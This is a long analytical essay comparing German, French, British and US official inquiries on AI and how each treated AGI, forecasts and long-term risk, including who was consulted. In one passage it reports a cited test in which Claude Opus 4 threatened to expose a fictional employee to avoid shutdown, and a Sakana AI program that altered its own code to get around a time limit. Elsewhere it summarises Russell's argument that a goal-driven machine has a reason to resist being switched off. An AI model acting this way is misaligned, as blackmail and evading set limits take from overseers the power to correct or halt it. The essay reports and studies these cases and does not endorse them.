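In the chapter on risk, the commission likewise recommended that lawmakers restrict their requirements to high-risk applications rather than treat all AI systems with suspicion. The more harm a system could do in a particular case, the more transparent it would have to be. A cancer diagnosis, for example, would need much more explanation than a music recommendation, which would need little. The commission wanted Germany to push for a uniform approach across the EU, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

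This works well for weak AI, since a system built for one task has one application, which an official can classify. A program that handles all of a company's office work has no single application. It might write a birthday card or dismiss an employee, and its developer can't list in advance everything customers will use it for. Regulators then need to look at what the model itself can do, as EU law later required.

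At least one member of the commission, the trade unionist Schröder, thought it had addressed control. He rated its report against 21 demands of the service union ver.di, using traffic-light colours. He gave green to 15 of them, including a ban on autonomous weapons, the rule that machines must never give people orders, and the demand that AI be "demonstrably controllable at all times" (*nachweislich jederzeit beherrschbar*). He gave red to protection for whistleblowers. If the demand for permanent control is taken literally, nobody could meet it for a system whose behaviour people often can't follow, which is how the commission had described learning systems fifteen pages before its recommendations on risk.

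The 71 dissenting votes record many disagreements. In one listed in the English summary, the Christian Democrats and several experts objected to the recommendations on data and on AI law. In the legal chapter, the majority had wanted to keep the EU data protection regulation's balance between data protection and innovation. Members were therefore willing to publish their disagreements over the details of policy, but neither this example nor the number of votes shows whether anyone also objected to the passage on page 50.

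### GPT-3 and the growth of computing power

OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, five months before the commission's report came out. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write short articles after seeing a few examples, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. It was far from general AI and often wrote nonsense, but it didn't fit the usual description of weak AI either, because nobody had built it for a particular task. The commission doesn't mention GPT-3 or any other system on page 50, though it may do so in the other 800 or so pages.

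The passage's scheme has a gap. It treats AI as either weak and made for one purpose or close to the whole range of human abilities, so a system that does hundreds of things moderately well fits neither category well. Most of the important systems of the following years were of this kind. The Villani mission's companion paper had the same gap.

The commission had noticed some of what made such systems possible. On page 48 it named five reasons for the rise of AI, including computing power that had "so far" grown exponentially. In the chapter on ecology, it quoted a technology magazine's report from the summer of 2019 that a single training run of a very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO2 emissions, about five times what a car emits over its lifetime. The commission treated the size of these networks as an environmental problem, but developers were making them larger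 because larger networks performed better. That was a reason to be less sure about the medium term.

### How the forecast has held up

The commission's forecast contains no years, so nobody can score it precisely. Six years have passed, which covers any reasonable meaning of "short term". The commission's own descriptions of 2030 suggest that "medium term" means about ten years, so it is too early to judge that part of the forecast.

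The fullest German review of later evidence is *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen*, a July 2026 position paper by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. Bitkom's members include more than 1,000 medium-sized companies, over 700 start-ups and almost all of the large international firms, and many of them would earn money if the government followed its advice. The paper adopts a definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which AGI equals or surpasses people in all or almost all cognitive abilities. The English version, *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026), calls AGI's arrival between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, "plausible, albeit not certain".

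Bitkom relies on four kinds of evidence and admits a weakness in nearly all of them:

- **A survey of several thousand AI researchers, published in 2024.** On average they gave a 25% chance of AGI by the early 2030s and 50% by some time in the 2040s. The definition was demanding and included physical tasks. The same group had repeatedly underestimated short-term progress, and some of its answers contradicted each other.
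- **Statements by heads of AI companies and leading scientists.** Some consider AGI very plausible within two to ten years. They know the technology best, and some of them profit from the claim.
- **The forecasting website Metaculus.** In early July 2026, its users' median date for AGI was early 2033, under a definition that includes robotics. They choose to take part, and nobody has checked how much they know about AI.
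- **Measurements of what AI systems can do.** The research organisation METR estimates how long a professional developer would need for the programming tasks that AI can complete by itself at a fixed success rate. The length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and the end of 2025, and about every three months from 2024 onwards.

If the last trend continued, Bitkom expected AI to manage 40-hour programming tasks within a year, with a 50% success rate. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a company would not keep a developer who failed half of their assignments. The forecast also concerns programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Bitkom points to similar growth in mathematics, driving and difficult science questions, though from different starting levels.

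This evidence counts against the commission's forecast but doesn't refute it. Bitkom still wrote of AGI as something in the future, so the strict version of the forecast, that machines won't soon match people across the board, had held until then. But a 25% chance by the early 2030s is not "very unlikely", so if "medium term" reached that far, the views of the researchers in that survey contradict the commission's sentence. The survey can't show that the commission misreported the opinions of 2020, because experts may have changed their minds since then.

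The literal version, that machines would not even come near human abilities, has held up less well. According to Bitkom, an Anthropic model showed in April 2026 that it could find thousands of unknown security flaws in all the common operating systems and browsers, work that takes people great skill. One can still argue that such systems are strong in some fields and poor in others, and that "near" should mean near in everything. The commission's statement that no system comes even close was fair in October 2020, but by 2026 it needed many qualifications.

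### Why the verdict depends on consciousness

Other German experts still say that AI is a long way from human intelligence, and they often mean something different by human intelligence. At the Science Media Center's press briefing *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* in August 2025, the computer scientist Holger Hoos preferred to define AGI as the complete range of human intelligence, which would include emotional intelligence. By that definition, he said, AGI is clearly very far from anything that exists. Unlike most people who make such statements, he was explicit that his answer follows from the definition.

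The German Ethics Council (Ethikrat), an independent body that advises parliament and government, went further in March 2023. In a statement on its report about humans and machines, the Ethikrat (2023) explained that one chapter identifies the features of human intelligence and reason that cannot be transferred to machines. For this reason, the report treats *Künstliche Intelligenz* throughout as a proper name, with a capital K. A lower-case k would make "artificial" an ordinary adjective and suggest that the machines have a kind of intelligence. This position comes close to denying that machines could have intelligence in the full human sense. It leaves open whether a machine without such reason could do the work of people who have it.

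If strong AI requires consciousness, the commission's forecast has almost no content. There is no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, so no achievement could prove the forecast wrong. Even if a program ran a ministry, a defender of the forecast could still say that the program was not conscious. If strong AI means only the ability to do what people do, anyone can check the forecast against what machines can do.

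The commission's wording on page 50 better fits the meaning based on ability, because it compares machines with human *abilities* and doesn't mention experience or feeling. The warning in the ethics chapter is closer to the meaning that requires consciousness. The commission could switch between the two without contradicting itself, because in 2020 the answer was the same for both.

*Plattform Lernende Systeme* ("learning systems platform") is an expert network that the federal research ministry funds. It has nearly 200 members from science, business and society, according to its *Fortschrittsbericht 2024/2025*. Its September 2025 fact sheet, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, describes strong AI as the full reproduction or simulation of human intelligence, including consciousness and intentionality. The network reports that "AGI" has largely replaced the term "strong AI", and that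 definitions of AGI range from useful performance to conscious experience. It writes that today's systems remain far from AGI without first choosing a definition, although the distance is a matter of engineering under only some of these definitions and nobody knows how to measure it under the rest.

The platform's experts give two kinds of reasons. Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, thinks that AI lacks common sense, doesn't reason logically and fails at new things, and that making models larger won't change this. These are claims about performance, which tests can settle. Jessica Heesen, an ethicist in Tübingen, argues that AI understands nothing, has no body and has nothing to lose, so it can't hope for anything. She calls superintelligence only an interesting thought experiment. Even if her premises are all true, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine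 could surpass people at research or strategy without hoping for anything.

The platform and Bitkom disagree on one point of fact, whether growth can continue. The platform reports the critics' view that further growth could already fail because developers have used most of the high-quality training data. Bitkom cites a 2024 calculation by the research organisation Epoch AI that data and computing power could keep growing at the recent pace until at least 2030 without any fundamental breakthrough. Bitkom has the stronger case because the platform gives no figures, but models may not keep improving even if that growth is possible.

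The fact sheet also makes a slip typical of the debate by presenting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as someone who bets on making existing systems larger. The article about him that it lists as a source is titled "Scaling large language models is not enough".

Still, the platform treats the subject far more seriously than the commission did on page 50. It asks how to ensure that an AGI acts in line with human values and how to prevent it from becoming independent. It also discusses who would be liable for an AGI's decisions and whether a conscious machine could have a right not to be switched off. Its philosopher Catrin Misselhorn considers a superintelligence that wants to destroy humanity improbable, but she also calls AI "more than an ordinary tool", which slightly corrects the commission. She sees the danger in the power that AI gives to a few people and in the lack of predictability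 and control that she considers a structural feature of AI.

### The federal government's answer of July 2025

The government has said less. In July 2025 it had to answer 30 questions from the AfD, a far-right opposition party, about AI systems that act on their own. The party cited a test in which Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being switched off. According to the AfD, the model did this in 84% of the scenarios. The party also cited a research program of the Japanese company Sakana AI that had changed its own code to get around a time limit.

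The Bundesregierung (2025) replied that it had no further information about the Claude tests. It said it learns about AI's abilities and risks from various sources, including the International AI Safety Report. It answered most of the other questions by referring to the EU's AI Act. Asked whether it was considering a moratorium on AI that can modify itself, it described the Act and added that Germany planned no national rules for AI models. Asked about special permits for systems with human-like decision-making, it pointed to a draft law specifying which authorities would supervise the market.

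The government's answers don't contain the terms "strong AI" or "AGI". Like the Act, they refer to "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many other products. Both national inquiries had lacked such a category. Makers of these models have to meet transparency and copyright requirements. Stricter requirements apply to models with "systemic risk", for instance because their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Neither the definition nor the requirements depend on whether a model is conscious or "really" thinks.

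The Act therefore goes beyond the commission's idea of regulating AI only by application. Two months after the government's answer, the platform funded by its own ministry wrote that these rules would probably not suffice for an AGI that pursues its own goals. The government had not discussed that case. It takes current risks seriously but leaves them mainly to the EU. Its answers don't show whether it considers general AI possible, near or dangerous.

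The sums were small. The government reported about €9.4 million for interdisciplinary research on safe and ethically responsible AI in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024. Another €50 million a year went to five university AI centres, which do some research of this kind among other work.

### Bitkom's change of emphasis

On the day the commission handed over its report in October 2020, Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, called it a mammoth work and a reference work that would have a lasting effect (Bitkom 2020). In 2026, Bitkom wrote that leaving an AGI scenario out of political planning was incompatible with a level-headed and intellectually clean approach. That criticism applies to the passage on page 50, though Bitkom wasn't referring to the commission in particular.

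Both bodies based their policy on an uncertain forecast. The commission thought human-like AI was very unlikely to come soon and focused on other topics. Bitkom thinks AGI is plausible by 2040 and concludes that Germany must plan for it, because the effects would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution and come much faster. It also lists loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation among the risks. Bitkom's argument is better because it weighs the size of the consequences as well as their likelihood.

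Its recommendations are harder to accept at face value. The first three are simpler rules for building data centres, better conditions for venture capital and easier access to data. Bitkom had published its own action plan for data centres in 2025, and companies complain about data protection in its surveys. More data centres would do little to prevent a loss of control over an AI system. The association itself says the measures would be worthwhile even if AGI took much longer, so AGI is hardly needed to justify them.

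Bitkom's strongest argument for German capacity resembles Villani's earlier worry about dependence. In mid-June 2026, the American government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off entirely at short notice. A German company that had built its work around either model could do nothing about it.

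Bitkom quotes the government's expert commission on research and innovation, which wrote in its 2026 report that some researchers predict artificial general intelligence (AGI) for about 2040 and others for an earlier date. By the summer of 2026, the federal government had set up an AI task force across its ministries, and the National Security Council had decided to create a German AI security institute. Bitkom welcomed both but saw no comprehensive preparation for AGI. It wants the task force or a similar body to take up the major strategic questions.

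The proposed institute is the part of the paper most concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the part that would bring Bitkom's members the least direct income. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million to set it up and €75 million a year after that, so that the state can test the most capable models itself. The proposal is based on the British AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. British officials told Bitkom that roughly another 150 people in their government work on AI policy alone, which Bitkom believes is several times the number in the German government.

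## Which experts sat on the inquiries and which were heard

The Villani mission heard one person well known for research on how machines smarter than people might escape control, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It also heard at least two prominent people who had publicly argued against such fears. None of the German study commission's 19 expert members specialized in this research. The commission may have invited a specialist as an outside witness, but the German records contain much less about witnesses than the French ones.

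### The French lists and figures

The French edition of the Villani report on the government website Vie publique ends with four pages of names under the heading *Personnes auditionnées* (people heard). The English edition has short biographies of Villani and his core team but not this list, so its readers can't check whom the mission spoke to.

The list names 415 people. It has 417 entries, but one is a working group of the Academy of Medicine, and the mathematician Yves Laszlo appears twice. Someone seems to have compiled it in a hurry. It spells Russell with one "l", and the separate list of written contributions misspells the Shift Project, a climate think tank, as the "Shit Project".

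In the newsletter of the Collège de France, Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, put the number higher, at 450 in France and abroad. Rounding may explain part of the gap, and people the team met on its travels may explain more. For example, the team went to London and Beijing, but nobody on the list is affiliated with a British or Chinese university, ministry or technology company.

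The two accounts of the online consultation also differ. Cassard gives a figure of 1,600 participants, while Villani's foreword to the report thanks "thousands of members of the general public" for their ideas. Villani may have included people who came to events or wrote in by other routes, or he may have overstated the number. The figure of 1,600 is more useful because it refers specifically to the online consultation. Neither source shows how many of these people, if any, raised strong AI.

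Villani described his method to OPECST on 7 December 2017, about halfway through his mission. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), about 600 people were by then in touch with the mission, some by invitation and some on their own initiative. The team had heard about 250 of them, mostly at round tables with organized debates, some arranged by theme and others by type of participant. The public website had only just opened. Villani hoped it would make citizens more aware of the choices ahead, and thought it could prove very important even if only one contribution in ten was interesting.

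The list of written contributions has more than a hundred entries, many from organizations that also had people at the hearings, such as IBM, Orange, McKinsey and INRIA. One entry is an organization called Think H+. The name may refer to transhumanism, which is commonly abbreviated "H+", but the list includes no explanation of the name.

### The core team and an unlisted adviser

Villani wrote that he had set up a full-time "dream team" of seven. Only one of them, Marc Schoenauer of INRIA, was an AI researcher. He had worked on optimization and machine learning since the late 1980s and had been president of the French AI association from 2002 to 2004. Four members came from the French Digital Council: Yann Bonnet, an engineer who ran its secretariat; Charly Berthet, a lawyer; Anne-Charlotte Cornut, who had a background in business and digital marketing; and François Levin, who had studied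 philosophy and public administration. Bertrand Rondepierre designed digital systems for the defence procurement agency, and Stella Biabiany-Rosier was the executive assistant. None of their biographies mentions work on general AI or its risks.

Schoenauer's career shows how an adviser's contacts can shape a list of witnesses. In 2003 he had founded a research team with Michèle Sebag of the national research centre CNRS, and the inquiry heard both her and a representative of the association he had led. Both were sensible choices for a French AI inquiry. But an inquiry team without contacts in the small, mostly English-speaking field of long-term AI risk would have had to look for people from that field deliberately.

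The foreword also thanks Yann Ollivier, a former research associate of Villani's who had specialized in AI. Villani drew on the expertise of Ollivier and other colleagues when he set the task force's first guidelines. Ollivier therefore had a chance to influence the inquiry before most of the witnesses did, but he is not listed among the people heard or the written contributors.

### The German expert members

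The party groups in the Bundestag named the experts on the German commission. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a June 2020 staffing list, shows members under the group that nominated them. It doesn't distinguish experts from politicians or give employers. This table lists the posts the experts publicly held around that time.

| Party group | Experts it named |
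|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (7) | Susanne Dehmel (Bitkom), Wolfgang Ecker (the chip maker Infineon), Alexander Filipović (media ethicist), Tina Klüwer (founder of a language technology firm), Antonio Krüger (the research centre DFKI), Jörg Müller-Lietzkow (media economist), Sebastian Wieczorek (the software company SAP) |
| SPD (4) | Sami Haddadin (roboticist), Jan Kuhlen (lawyer), Lena-Sophie Müller (Initiative D21, a non-profit network on digital society), Lothar Schröder (the union ver.di) |
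| AfD (2) | Boris Hollas (computer scientist), Knut Löschke (IT entrepreneur) |
| FDP (2) | Aljoscha Burchardt (DFKI), Andrea Martin (IBM) |
| The Left (2) | Florian Butollo (sociologist of work), Katharina Zweig (computer scientist) |
| Greens (2) | Hannah Bast (computer scientist), Stefan Heumann (a think tank on technology policy) |

Some choices look like party politics. The Social Democrats picked a trade unionist, the Left a sociologist of work, and the Christian Democrats several people from large companies. Other choices are less predictable, since almost any party could have picked Zweig or Bast. A researcher on superintelligence had no obvious sponsor, because no party in the Bundestag had made the subject one of its issues.

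In *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor*, the Social Democrats Bartol and Röspel introduced Haddadin as one of Germany's leading robotics researchers. They described the commission's work as covering the main legal, ethical, economic, social and ecological questions about AI. Haddadin's work on safety concerned physical harm. He had studied how hard a robot arm can hit a person before it causes injury.

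Zweig was probably the member whose research came closest to what Villani wrote about courts and police software. Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018) reports that her laboratory critically examines how people use algorithms, including algorithmic decision-making systems. Her work on systems in use suited the inquiry, which decided to focus on weak AI.

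Each expert sat in two of the six project groups. Filipović, the only ethicist, sat in the groups on government and the media. The four experts named by the Left and the Greens were deputy members of their project groups, while the other fifteen were full members. Members of parliament chaired all six groups, one from each party.

The outside witnesses are harder to trace. Schröder and Röspel count 94 sittings but don't separate hearings from internal work, or public sittings from closed ones. The coalition had voted down the Greens' demand that every sitting be public, so presumably some were closed. The staffing list covers only members. A specialist in long-term risk could therefore have spoken at a sitting without appearing in either document.

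### Who they were, by field and employer

The next table sorts the 415 people on the French list and the 19 German experts by the affiliation printed beside each name, even if it is out of date or incomplete. It counts each person once. Yann LeCun counts as industry because the list places him at Facebook's AI laboratory, though he was also a professor in New York. State-owned companies such as the railway SNCF also count as industry, and public hospitals and public investment banks as public service.

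The French list rarely gives a researcher's field, so the table classifies French researchers by affiliation or, where that doesn't reveal the field, by published work. Anyone whose field still isn't obvious is in the large row for computer science and other research. The Germans are classified by the posts listed above. Anyone known for work on long-term AI risk is counted in the row for that work, even if they also fit another.

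| Field or employer | People heard by the Villani mission | German expert members |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, including business associations, investors and consultancies | 166 | 6 |
| Civil service, armed forces and public agencies, including international ones | 87 | 0 |
| Computer science and other research | 71 | 6 |
| Associations, think tanks and others | 40 | 2 |
| Law, practising and academic | 19 | 1 |
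| Members and staff of parliament | 10 | 0 (19 members sat alongside the experts) |
| Philosophy and ethics | 8 | 1 |
| Social science | 8 | 2 |
| Trade unions | 5 | 1 |
| Research on long-term AI risk | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 415 | 19 |

Someone else applying the same rule would probably move a dozen or two of the French names, mostly between industry, associations and public agencies. The last row depends less on such choices. Its main borderline case is Nicolas Miailhe, a founder of The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. The table puts him with the think tanks because his organization dealt with AI policy in general. Moving him to the last row would raise the French number there from one to two.

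People from industry made up 40% of those Villani's mission heard. The telephone company Orange had six people on the list, more than all the trade unions together. This fits a report that was largely about industrial policy, but it also means that most of the people heard had reasons to talk about data, money and recruitment.

The columns aren't strictly comparable. A German expert sat on the commission for up to two years, helped write the text and could publish a dissenting vote, whereas a French witness may have spoken for ten minutes at a round table and never seen a draft. One specialist in long-term risk among the 19 German experts would have had far more influence over the text than one among the 415 French witnesses.

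### Stuart Russell and the sceptics

Russell had co-written the standard university textbook on AI, so he was an obvious person to invite whatever the mission thought of superintelligence. He had also founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on keeping advanced machines under human control. He argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct or ill will, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them.

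This argument does not appear in the pages on control in the ethics part of Villani's report. Perhaps Russell didn't raise it. He was campaigning against autonomous weapons in November 2017, while the mission was at work, and the team may have wanted to hear about those. Or perhaps he did raise it, and the team was unconvinced or thought it belonged in the version Villani was planning for the general public. The list gives only Russell's name and university, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

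It is also unclear where they met. The team visited Palo Alto, which is near Berkeley, but the foreword doesn't say whom the team saw there. Even less is known about the visit to London. DeepMind, the Google subsidiary whose declared aim was general AI, has its headquarters there. Villani mentioned the company's new ethics department in his report, but the list includes no one from DeepMind, OpenAI or the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk. The person listed with the closest link to these groups is Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn who had helped to fund OpenAI at its start.

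Several people on the list were sceptical, though about different things:

- Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had published his book against the idea of the singularity seven months before the mission began.
- LeCun thought that human-level AI was possible in the long run and wanted to help build it, but he had repeatedly dismissed the fear that it would turn on people.
- The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier had criticized transhumanism for years, mainly for its impoverished picture of human beings.
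- Luc Julia, then at Samsung, brought out a book in 2019 whose title declares that artificial intelligence doesn't exist. This was after the hearings, so it isn't certain how firmly he held that view when the mission met him.

The two clear, declared sceptics are Ganascia, who doubted the singularity, and LeCun, who doubted the danger. Villani's text also credits LeCun with starting an ethics partnership between the large technology companies. The mission heard the other side from Russell, but the sceptics were better represented.

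The list also omits Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who was the best-known French populariser of the opposite view. He published a widely discussed book on the coming rivalry between human and artificial intelligence in October 2017, one month into the mission. His absence may reflect a judgement on the quality of his arguments, which many researchers disliked. The mission did hear Yves Cochet, a former environment minister whose institute studies the collapse of industrial civilization, presumably about energy and ecology. It was therefore willing to listen to someone with a catastrophic view of the future.

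The list included at least three science fiction writers: Anne-Caroline Paucot, whose stories are in the report; the legal historian Ugo Bellagamba; and the Airbus engineer Jean-Claude Dunyach. The mission therefore heard more science fiction writers than specialists in long-term AI risk. Villani put great weight on the imagination, so the mission probably chose at least Paucot because she wrote science fiction.

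None of the German experts had made opposition to the singularity a public cause the way Ganascia had, and none was an advocate for taking the subject seriously. Most worked on language technology, chips, robots, data or the effects of software on society, and their professional reputations didn't depend on a position for or against strong AI. This may help explain why the commission's sentence on the scientific dispute over human-like AI is so neutral, though a compromise between rival parties tends to be neutral anyway.

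### The guests at the summit of March 2018

Villani presented his report at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018, at a summit that President Emmanuel Macron closed by announcing the national strategy. The speakers included Russell, LeCun, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The report was already finished by then, and neither Altman nor Hassabis is on the list of people heard, so the programme is not evidence of whom the mission consulted.

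According to Cassard, Altman and the president of the CNRS discussed worldwide competition in AI, and Hassabis and the French finance minister discussed how to create AI champions. Altman and Hassabis both led laboratories that were trying to build general AI, but the organizers gave them topics in economic policy. Russell and the mathematician Stéphane Mallat had a session on the limits and possibilities of neural networks, which may have led them to discuss general AI.

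Cassard's account of the session mentions that Russell spoke at a public event on AI in Paris, but reports only Mallat's remarks. Mallat said that AI needed demystifying and that its purpose is to answer questions from data, for instance to recognize an animal in a picture or make a diagnosis. The account appeared in the newsletter of the Collège, where Mallat held a chair, so its focus on him is unsurprising.

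Macron ended the day by raising the idea of a "GIEC" for AI, after the French name of the UN's climate panel. It would provide independent expertise from around the world and help organize democratic debate on scientific developments. Such a standing body could consider long-term risk, but Cassard's account doesn't show whether Macron intended this.

### What the names can and cannot prove

The mission's list of people heard is good evidence of access. It shows that Russell and Ganascia each had an opportunity to put their case, and that Orange had more opportunities than the unions did. It also rules out the claim that Villani ignored long-term risk because the mission heard no expert on it.

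The list is much weaker evidence about influence. It lists people who came once to a crowded round table in the same way as those who advised the team for weeks, and it doesn't give dates, subjects or the names of those who sat together. Villani cites "many experts" on autonomous weapons, for example, but the list doesn't show who they were or whether they had studied the question. Similarly, the German membership list doesn't show who drafted the passage on weak AI or who argued about it.

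Membership also doesn't reliably predict what an organization will think later. Dehmel, a senior manager at Bitkom, sat on the commission that set AGI aside, an approach Bitkom criticized in 2026. The staffing list doesn't show whether Dehmel objected at the time. Bitkom probably changed its view because the technology had changed.

There is also some evidence that the French authors had formed their attitude to the subject before many of the hearings. At the OPECST session in December 2017, when some 200 people had still to be heard, Villani told his colleagues that a few powerful myths, which hardly changed, weighed on AI. His examples were *The Matrix*, in which machines enslave humanity, and two of the films he later named in the report. He wanted richer stories and a calmer public, partly because small firms were already refusing, out of fear, to buy AI. He made a similar argument in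 his introduction three months later.

Others at the same session shared the attitude. Dominique Gillot, a former senator and co-author of OPECST's AI report, said that she and her colleague had guarded against received ideas and science-fiction "myths". Their report's title called for a controlled, useful and "demystified" AI. It came out before Villani's mission began, and Villani told the session that it had been very useful in preparing his own report. Of all the contributors, OPECST had the most visible influence on the Villani report's vocabulary.

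## How British and American official texts compare

Four official texts from other countries help show whether the French and German inquiries were unusually dismissive of strong AI and the singularity. They are a British and an American report from October 2016, a British parliamentary report from April 2018, and a British government strategy from September 2021. All four mention general AI or superintelligence, and they differ more from each other than a simple contrast between English-speaking and continental countries would suggest.

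### The four texts and the room they gave the subject

The first two of these texts came out on the same day, 12 October 2016, eleven months before Villani started work. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). It is mostly about jobs, skills, ethics and a robotics council that ministers had promised but never set up. It discusses general AI in most of one of its 99 paragraphs and in a few remarks elsewhere.

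In 2016, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The subcommittee that developed it included officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies, including the CIA and NASA. The 40-page report discusses general AI and the singularity for about a page near the beginning, and returns to general AI in two pages on how to monitor progress.

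A House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018, less than three weeks after Villani presented his report. The committee's brief covered the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. The report's summary mentions superintelligent machines in half a sentence.

The British government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 is a ten-year plan, mainly for research, skills and industry. Its chapter on governance includes a short passage on general AI.

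### Possibility and timing

The White House report has the most precise answers. The council defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. This definition is based on ability and doesn't require consciousness. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it very unlikely within 20 years. Readers can check that forecast in 2036, but they can't check the German commission's in the same way because its "short or medium term" has no end date.

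The council's reasons were that researchers had made little headway in decades of trying to expand narrow AI (the usual English term for weak AI) into general AI, and that experts had been too optimistic before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

But some of the council's own evidence conflicted with this view. Sixteen pages later it cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040, so they can hardly have thought it very unlikely by 2036. Müller and Bostrom had found many of their respondents at conferences on general AI, so the answers may lean towards early dates, and the council called them highly uncertain. The council also cited a review that found technology forecasts for more than ten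 years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, which was a reason to doubt the 20-year forecast in the covering letter too.

The council described the singularity as the same chain of self-improving machines that I. J. Good had described. In a footnote, it added that it was far from certain that such explosive growth was likely "or even possible", and that machine intelligence might just as plausibly keep increasing gradually after passing the human level. Unlike Villani's introduction, the footnote contains an argument for doubting the singularity. The argument does not rule out superintelligence, because machines could still surpass people gradually.

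The Commons committee was more neutral. It wrote that general AI did not yet exist, and that there was "continuing debate" about when people might achieve it and "whether it is even possible". On timing, it added only that some of AI's more transformational effects might still be decades away. The German commission took almost the same position on general AI four years later.

Their working definition of AI covers only software that "specializes in a single area or task", which looks like a decision to leave general AI out. They took it from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission for Transpolitica, a think tank with close links to transhumanism. Transpolitica's members took radical technological change more seriously than almost anyone in Westminster, so a narrow definition of AI is poor evidence that its author thinks general AI absurd.

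The Lords committee used "AI" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise, because recent progress had been in those systems and there had been little in general AI. Its reasoned exclusion of general AI is much like the German one. The 2021 strategy gives no date for general AI. The government conceded that the idea may seem like science fiction, but pointed out that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field.

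### Danger, and the people who raised it

After noting the continuing debate, the Commons committee quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three colleagues that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction "would be a mistake, and potentially our worst mistake ever". One of the three was Stuart Russell, who later spoke to the Villani mission. The MPs neither endorsed nor disputed the warning before turning to robots in the next paragraph.

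They did hear from a specialist. The transcript of their first hearing, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), begins with the chair, Nicola Blackwood, contrasting Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was decades away. Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, told her that it was "an extremely long way away". Later in the session, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, made the case for paying attention anyway:

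- General AI might be decades off, but it could transform society so thoroughly that people should already try to understand how it could go well or badly.
- For most technologies it would be too early to do this work, since research gets easier once there is something to test. He thought the possible scale of the change justified an exception.
- Parliament shouldn't try to settle the long-term questions yet. It should write today's rules so that they would still work if AI systems became radically more capable.

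The third point was practical advice for legislators, and would have fitted easily into either continental report.

Cotton-Barratt was one of only 12 people who gave oral evidence, whereas the Villani mission heard one such specialist among 415. His institute also submitted written evidence with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two other organizations that worked on long-term risk. But the committee made little use of their expertise in that subject. Its ethics chapter cited Cotton-Barratt on why nobody could explain a computer's moves in the board game Go, on the privacy of patient data and on Britain's lead in research. It also cited his answer about general AI, but to support a broader statement that the ethical and legal issues raised by AI deserved attention now.

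Three of the MPs visited DeepMind in London and questioned two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit covers games, health care, ethics and safety, but doesn't mention general AI, the company's declared aim. Elsewhere the MPs described a "kill switch" that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were developing to let people interrupt a system without it learning to avoid interruption. This is close to the central problem in Russell's work. The committee treated the switch as a matter of checking that software works properly and did not connect it with the warning that Russell had signed.

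The White House heard a much wider range of opinion. It co-hosted five workshops and received 161 written responses to a public request. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies the risks of general AI, reprinted excerpts from some of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It chose excerpts about safety and long-term outcomes, so they show the range of the arguments but not how common each one was.

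Bostrom proposed four research topics that he thought were ready to start on. Two were how to remove a machine's incentive to resist interruption and how to stop it from reaching its goal by a destructive shortcut. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where people try to break their own systems. He feared that the habit of building something and seeing what happens would be a bad way to approach a superintelligent machine. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money to help systems learn what their users value. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

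The sceptics were at least as blunt as Villani. Stephen Smith reported on behalf of the main American association of AI researchers that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Sven Koenig, representing another professional body, wanted to "demystify" AI, as OPECST later did, and thought superintelligence might never come. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

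Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. Jessica Heesen's later argument against superintelligence contains the same confusion between consciousness and ability.

The council described a worst case in which machines escaped human understanding and control, leaving people at best no longer in control of their destiny and at worst extinct. It called this a "dystopian vision" long used by science fiction writers, and also presented the more positive view held by many researchers. Neither the French nor the German passage states what the feared outcome is.

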